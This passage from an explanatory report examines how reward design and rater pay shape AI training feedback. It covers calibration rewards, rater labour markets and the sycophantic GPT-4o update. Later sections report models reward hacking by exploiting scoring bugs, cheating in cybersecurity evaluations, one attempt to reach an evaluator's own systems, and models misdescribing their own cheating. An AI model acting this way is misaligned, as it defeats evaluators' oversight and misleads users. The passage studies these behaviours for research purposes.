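| Rater's parameters | Accuracy on familiar kinds of data | Accuracy on other datasets | Image score after training |
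|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 |

*The image model scored 74.1 before this training.*

The 4-billion-parameter rater was less accurate than the 2-billion-parameter one on data similar to their training data, but the image model trained with it was better. Accuracy on other datasets predicted the image model's quality somewhat better, probably because the image model's training also produces images unlike those the rater was trained on.

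Neither accuracy test used images from late in training, when a rater is most likely to fail. Wu and colleagues infer from the continued variation in rewards that their larger raters resisted reward hacking. That variation suggests that the images stayed diverse, but it does not show that the raters scored them correctly. The human evaluations are better evidence that the larger raters remained useful.

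### Rewarding honest confidence

An AI rater that recognises its own uncertainty can pass difficult items to a person. Ordinary training discourages this because a lucky guess earns full reward and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR that also rewards calibration. The model gives an answer and its confidence $q$, and earns

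$$c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the same quadratic scoring rule that experimenters can use to pay people for honest beliefs. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence loses 1. If the model's chance of being right is $p$ and it reports this honestly, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

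The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions, two-thirds of which lacked some of the text needed to answer them. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
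| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the correctness reward had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model that was right 63% of the time would get by always claiming certainty. Adding the calibration reward almost eliminated the error, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a similar experiment on maths problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar tasks, however, an error of 0.21 remained, so a developer would still need to check the model's confidence on each new kind of item.

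The size of the calibration term relative to the correctness reward matters. If we multiply that term by $w$, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes

$$p - w\,p(1-p)$$

At $w = 3$, a model that is 50% sure of its answer has an expected reward of −0.25. It could get zero instead by giving an absurd answer with no confidence, and this scores higher on average whenever the model is less than two-thirds sure. At $w = 1$ or below, an honest attempt always scores at least as well on average.

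Some scoring rules have this problem at any weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that logarithmic scoring, whose penalty has no upper limit, can lead a model to give wrong answers with near-zero confidence. If correctness and the logarithmic score had equal weight, this would earn more reward than an honest attempt whenever the model was less than about 65% sure. Increasing the correctness reward lowers that cut-off but never removes it.

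Damani and colleagues tested models that answer questions rather than rate answers, but the same reward could train an AI rater on comparisons with known verdicts. Choosing between A and B would make the problem easier. If a rater thinks A has a 60% chance of being better, choosing B with 40% confidence has the same expected calibration penalty as choosing A with 60% confidence, but is less likely to be right. A would therefore be the better choice whatever the weight on the calibration penalty. The developer would only need to make sure that an invalid verdict with zero confidence did not earn a higher reward than either choice.

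### When it pays to abstain

A simpler approach lets the model decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $k$ and abstaining earns 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - k(1-p)$ from answering, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer ($k$) | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
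| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining. With a penalty, answering has the higher expected reward only above a certain confidence threshold. This threshold depends on the ratio of the amounts, not on their overall size, as it does when an employer pays people for admitting that they don't know. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $k$ and abstaining loses $a$, the threshold falls from $k/(1+k)$ to $(k-a)/(1+k)$. TruthRL, a training method from 2025, gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so its threshold is 50%.

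An AI rater could abstain by passing an item to a person. Suppose a wrong label does $5 of harm, and a human check costs 50 cents and is always right. The rater should then send the person any item it is less than 90% sure about, so the developer would set $k$ to 9.

GRPO's normalisation does not cancel the effect of this ratio, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength of the training signal but not its direction. Suppose a rater makes eight attempts at one item, with four right verdicts, two wrong ones and two abstentions. At $k = 1$, its verdicts average one-third of a point, so training favours giving a verdict over abstaining. At $k = 3$, they average minus one-third of a point, so training favours abstaining.

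A large penalty can still stall training early on. If a rater is 60% accurate and can't yet tell easy items from hard ones, each verdict at $k = 9$ loses 3 points on average, so training would favour abstaining on everything. Once every attempt at an item was an abstention, all the attempts would earn the same reward, and GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as the rater improves might avoid this.

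Even a well-chosen threshold would not protect a rater from misleading answers unlike those in its training data, because the rater might be confident and wrong. One possible remedy, used in the word game, is to train the critic alongside the clue-giver so that it can adapt as the clues change. With open-ended answers, people or programs would also need to keep checking a sample of the policy's latest outputs, because the rater can't learn about new errors until these checks find them.

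## Observations of labelling markets and deployed models

Outside experiments, companies change raters' pay and models' training rewards for business reasons, and they usually change other things at the same time. Job listings, news reports and companies' accounts of failures are therefore good evidence of how large rewards are and how raters and models behave in real work, but weaker evidence of how a larger reward would have changed that behaviour.

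### What AI companies pay raters

Fortune (2023) recounts a January 2023 *Time* report that workers in Kenya had earned $2 an hour for helping to make ChatGPT less toxic. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to train and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher rate in its title.

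As top pay rose, the work, the workers' qualifications and the countries they live in also changed, so these figures do not describe a 200-fold raise for one job. AI companies now buy expert judgement as well as simple labels. Contractors for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, grade financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that 80% of them were in the United States.

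Pay also varies widely within the same kind of work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly rates that platforms advertise on their public job boards. On 4 December 2026, it covered 3,988 open roles.

| Kind of work | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $300 (Surge AI) | $24 (Volga Partners) |
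| Attacking models to find weaknesses, open to US residents | $150 (AfterQuery) | $50 (Mercor) |
| Medicine and nursing, all countries | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Software and IT, all countries | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Any difference in feedback quality between the $150 platform and the $50 one could have causes other than pay, because the platforms probably recruit different people, give them items of different difficulty and check their work differently. Raters also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, which make it hard for outsiders to compare pay with quality at all.

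An advertised rate can also be well above what a rater earns for their time. In a survey of American data workers by CWA, a US trade union, the median wage was $15 an hour and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. At $15 an hour, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones would earn $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour.

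### Pay cuts and shorter time limits

One change at Mercor comes closer to testing the effect of pay. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that in late 2025 the company ended a project called Musen, which paid contractors $21 an hour to analyse videos, and offered them a project called Nova at $16 an hour with a promise of steadier work. A contractor who switched said the tasks were nearly identical. A Mercor spokesperson called the contractors' claims inaccurate.

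If the contractor's description is right, pay fell by 24% while the work stayed almost the same. But the contractors had also just lost a project they expected to last until December, and those with better options may have left, either of which could affect quality. Workers in the button-clicking experiment did worse after their bonus fell, which gives some reason to expect less careful work here, but nobody can tell whether that happened without accuracy figures from both projects.

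A company can also reduce the reward for careful work without changing the advertised rate. A contractor for a leading AI lab told Bianet (*Humans in the machine*, October 2026) that the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time. Suppose careful work on an item takes 30 minutes and the limit falls from 40 minutes to 20. A careful rater would earn nothing for the item, while one who skims it would still be paid.

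This is one contractor's account, but the complaint is common. More than half of the workers in CWA's survey who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. In 2023, a rater working on Google's chatbot described automatic warnings for taking too long, though Google disputed this. These reports are better evidence of how raters experience time limits than of how many errors the limits cause.

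### Spam and the use of chatbots

The best-documented case of bad work concerns Scale AI, a large data-labelling company. Futurism, citing an investigation by *Inc.*, describes a programme called Bulba Experts, which was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models, and in many cases they were still paid.

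Scale AI disputed the story, saying in a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) that it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be true, since a company can pay for a bad answer and delete it later. That might protect the customer's model, but it would give spammers no reason to stop. The reports do not describe a change in payment size, but they suggest that many payments did not depend on quality. If so, larger payments would have made spam more profitable.

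Chatbots have made this kind of cheating easier. Veselovsky and colleagues warned in 2023 that crowdworkers were using language models to finish tasks faster. A Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that some contractors had been caught using AI to rate AI outputs (Tangermann, *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*). "Some" could mean a handful of people or thousands, so her statement doesn't show how common the practice is. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software to make sure they don't cut corners.

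Raters' use of chatbots does harm when the developer doesn't know about it, even though a chatbot may judge more accurately than a tired rater. If ten raters consult the same chatbot, their labels will share its errors but may look like ten independent human judgements. The developer also pays human wages for feedback it could have bought much more cheaply from an AI rater.

Whether higher pay would discourage this depends on the checks. Suppose a careful judgement takes five minutes and a chatbot's takes one. The rater values each minute at $v$ and earns $p$ per item, and with probability $d$ the employer catches the shortcut and withholds the payment. Honest work is the better choice when

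$$p - 5v > (1-d)\,p - v, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d\,p > 4v$$

At CWA's median wage of 25 cents a minute, the four minutes saved by a shortcut are worth $1. If the employer catches half of all shortcuts, honest work is more profitable when an item pays more than $2. If the employer catches one in ten, the item has to pay more than $10. Without checks, the shortcut is more profitable however much the item pays. Employers can strengthen the deterrent by dismissing anyone they catch, because a well-paid rater then also risks losing future earnings.

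Higher pay also makes cheating more profitable for people who never intended to do honest work or who lack the expertise for it. If the employer catches one shortcut in ten, raising the payment from $2 to $5 raises the average profit from one minute of cheating from $1.55 to $4.25. So a raise could make existing raters more honest while attracting more fraudulent applicants. This fits the relevance-judgement study in which higher pay went with clearly better labels only among workers with a good record. Screening helps keep out fraudulent applicants (Mercor says it accepts only 1–2% of applicants), but it can't replace checks on the work.

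### Whether payment itself erodes human data

In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is more fundamental than low pay or poor checks, because relying on money gradually damages the data people produce. The position paper was also titled *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*.

They expect crowding out to build up over time. As workers lose interest in the task, quality falls, so companies add incentives and tighten their control, which leaves workers with even less sense of choice. Splitting the work into tiny, repetitive pieces makes this worse because workers lose sight of its purpose. Eventually they try to finish as quickly as possible, and using a chatbot is the obvious way to do that.

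Santy and colleagues support this with a 1973 experiment by Lepper and colleagues on preschool children who already liked drawing. Some were promised a reward and received it, some received an unexpected reward, and some received nothing. Later, when no reward was offered, the children who had been promised one spent less time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also slightly worse. Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid volunteers produce some of the most useful data on the internet.

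Neither example transfers easily to rating work. The drawing experiment's main result concerns behaviour after the reward stopped, whereas working raters continue to be paid. The children also enjoyed drawing, but few people would compare hundreds of chatbot answers for fun. The experiment did not vary the size of the reward either. Wikipedia's volunteers choose subjects that interest them, and other volunteers correct their mistakes, so good motivation is only one possible reason for the quality of their work.

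Santy and colleagues acknowledge that freelance platforms, which pay more than microtask platforms, often get better work. They cite several experiments as evidence that higher pay improves quality, although one of these, by Mason and Watts, found that higher pay increased only the amount of work. Volunteers can also stop cooperating. Santy and colleagues describe how some Stack Overflow users changed or deleted their answers when they learned that others would profit from them.

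Underpayment and weak checking could explain most of the same facts. Raters have a reason to use a chatbot, however interesting the work, if they earn $15 an hour, have too little time for each item and see careless work go unpunished. The spread of chatbots also cut the time needed to fake an answer, so cheating could have increased after 2022 even if nobody's motivation changed. At least some companies also seem to have cut pay, whereas the crowding-out account predicts that they would keep raising incentives.

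Unclear instructions may also cause poor data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert expects developers to discard more of the early batches in a data contract for poor quality, and describes the first weeks as a time for the developer and vendor to refine their goals and methods. Raters may produce poor data at that stage because they do not yet know what the developer wants.

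For routine rating, low pay and weak checks seem the better explanation, because the reported cases feature both and a bonus for quality could help in the proofreading experiments. Crowding out, in which payment erodes motivation, may matter more for volunteers or for experts who take pride in their judgement. A long project could test the two explanations by paying a random half of the raters more for checked work. Any improvement in their ratings relative to the other half should last if underpayment is the problem, but shrink or reverse over the months if payment erodes motivation.

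Santy and colleagues' preferred remedy is to collect data through activities people enjoy, especially games. In the ESP Game of 2004, thousands of players labelled millions of images. But Santy and colleagues know of no machine-learning project that has kept such a game going for long, and checking legal briefs against a rubric seems hard to make entertaining.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

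Users rate models too, usually without pay, and developers can turn their ratings into a training reward. This contributed to a public failure in April 2025, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

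The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A reward can lose influence in this way without getting any smaller. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

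| Weight on primary reward | Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The primary reward is the same size in every row, but the higher score it gives to candour has less influence as the weight on user ratings grows.

OpenAI's explanation fits this arithmetic, but the case is not a clean test of it because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have contributed to the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's account includes neither the weights nor results for a version trained without the user ratings, so it is impossible to say how much of the flattery came from the new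 reward.

Before release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If users rate agreeable answers more highly, their ratings will encourage flattery in training and then make the flattering model look like an improvement in tests. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

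Paying users for each rating would probably not have helped. Many may have sincerely preferred the flattering answers at the time, so the mistake was treating that preference as a measure of quality.

A small fault can spread through training data as well as through rewards. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by an advocacy group, describes OpenAI models that learned during training to mention creatures. OpenAI used some of their outputs to fine-tune new models, and the habit became a fixation in several of them. After the first round, the habit could grow through copied examples even if the reward that started it did not increase.

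### How often released models cheat

Reward hacking is now common enough that several organisations measure it in released models. In mid-2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted a task's set-up to get impossibly high scores. METR does not attribute this to misunderstanding, because the models disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

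A year later, every model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The tests, described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, require a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system without leaving the permitted area. An automated monitor looked for violations, but it can miss some, so the true rates may be higher. In one task that was accidentally impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

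More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI concludes that how much a model cheats depends substantially on the details of its training, including training meant to align it with people's intentions. Asking a model whether it had cheated was not a reliable way to find out. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

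The newest figures come from Gray Swan, a security startup that launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* report these figures, which cover 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
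| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Their order may depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, since a model that always cheated in one of 25 equally weighted scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. One or two scenarios can't account for rates above 50%.

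Even the lowest rate could matter in heavy use. Gray Swan notes that agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. Given 50 opportunities as tempting as those in the test, a model with a cheating rate of 0.8% would have about a one-in-three chance of cheating at least once. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be almost 90%. These figures are only a rough guide, because ordinary tasks may offer fewer or less obvious loopholes.

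None of these rates isolates the effect of reward size. The developers used different models, training tasks, answer checks and reward weights. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they also try to prevent reward hacking during training and reduce it in the models they release. A low rate could therefore come from smaller rewards for exploitable tasks, from tasks with fewer loopholes, or from later training that removed the behaviour.

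The tests do not vary the reward either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on tasks in which they could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby data or tamper with the functions used to evaluate them. Some tasks are linked into longer chains, which changes how long the model has to work and perhaps how many chances it has to cheat, but not the reward it received in training.

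Changing the instructions does not reliably prevent reward hacking. In one set of results in MIRI's overview, the hacking rate was 80% with both the original prompt and a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request for methods the task's designer had probably intended. All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests that each may come from only a few runs, so the differences could be due to chance.

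Developers are in a better position than outside evaluators to measure the effect of reward size. They could train copies of one model with different reward weights, keep the tasks and checks the same, and run every copy through a test like Gray Swan's.
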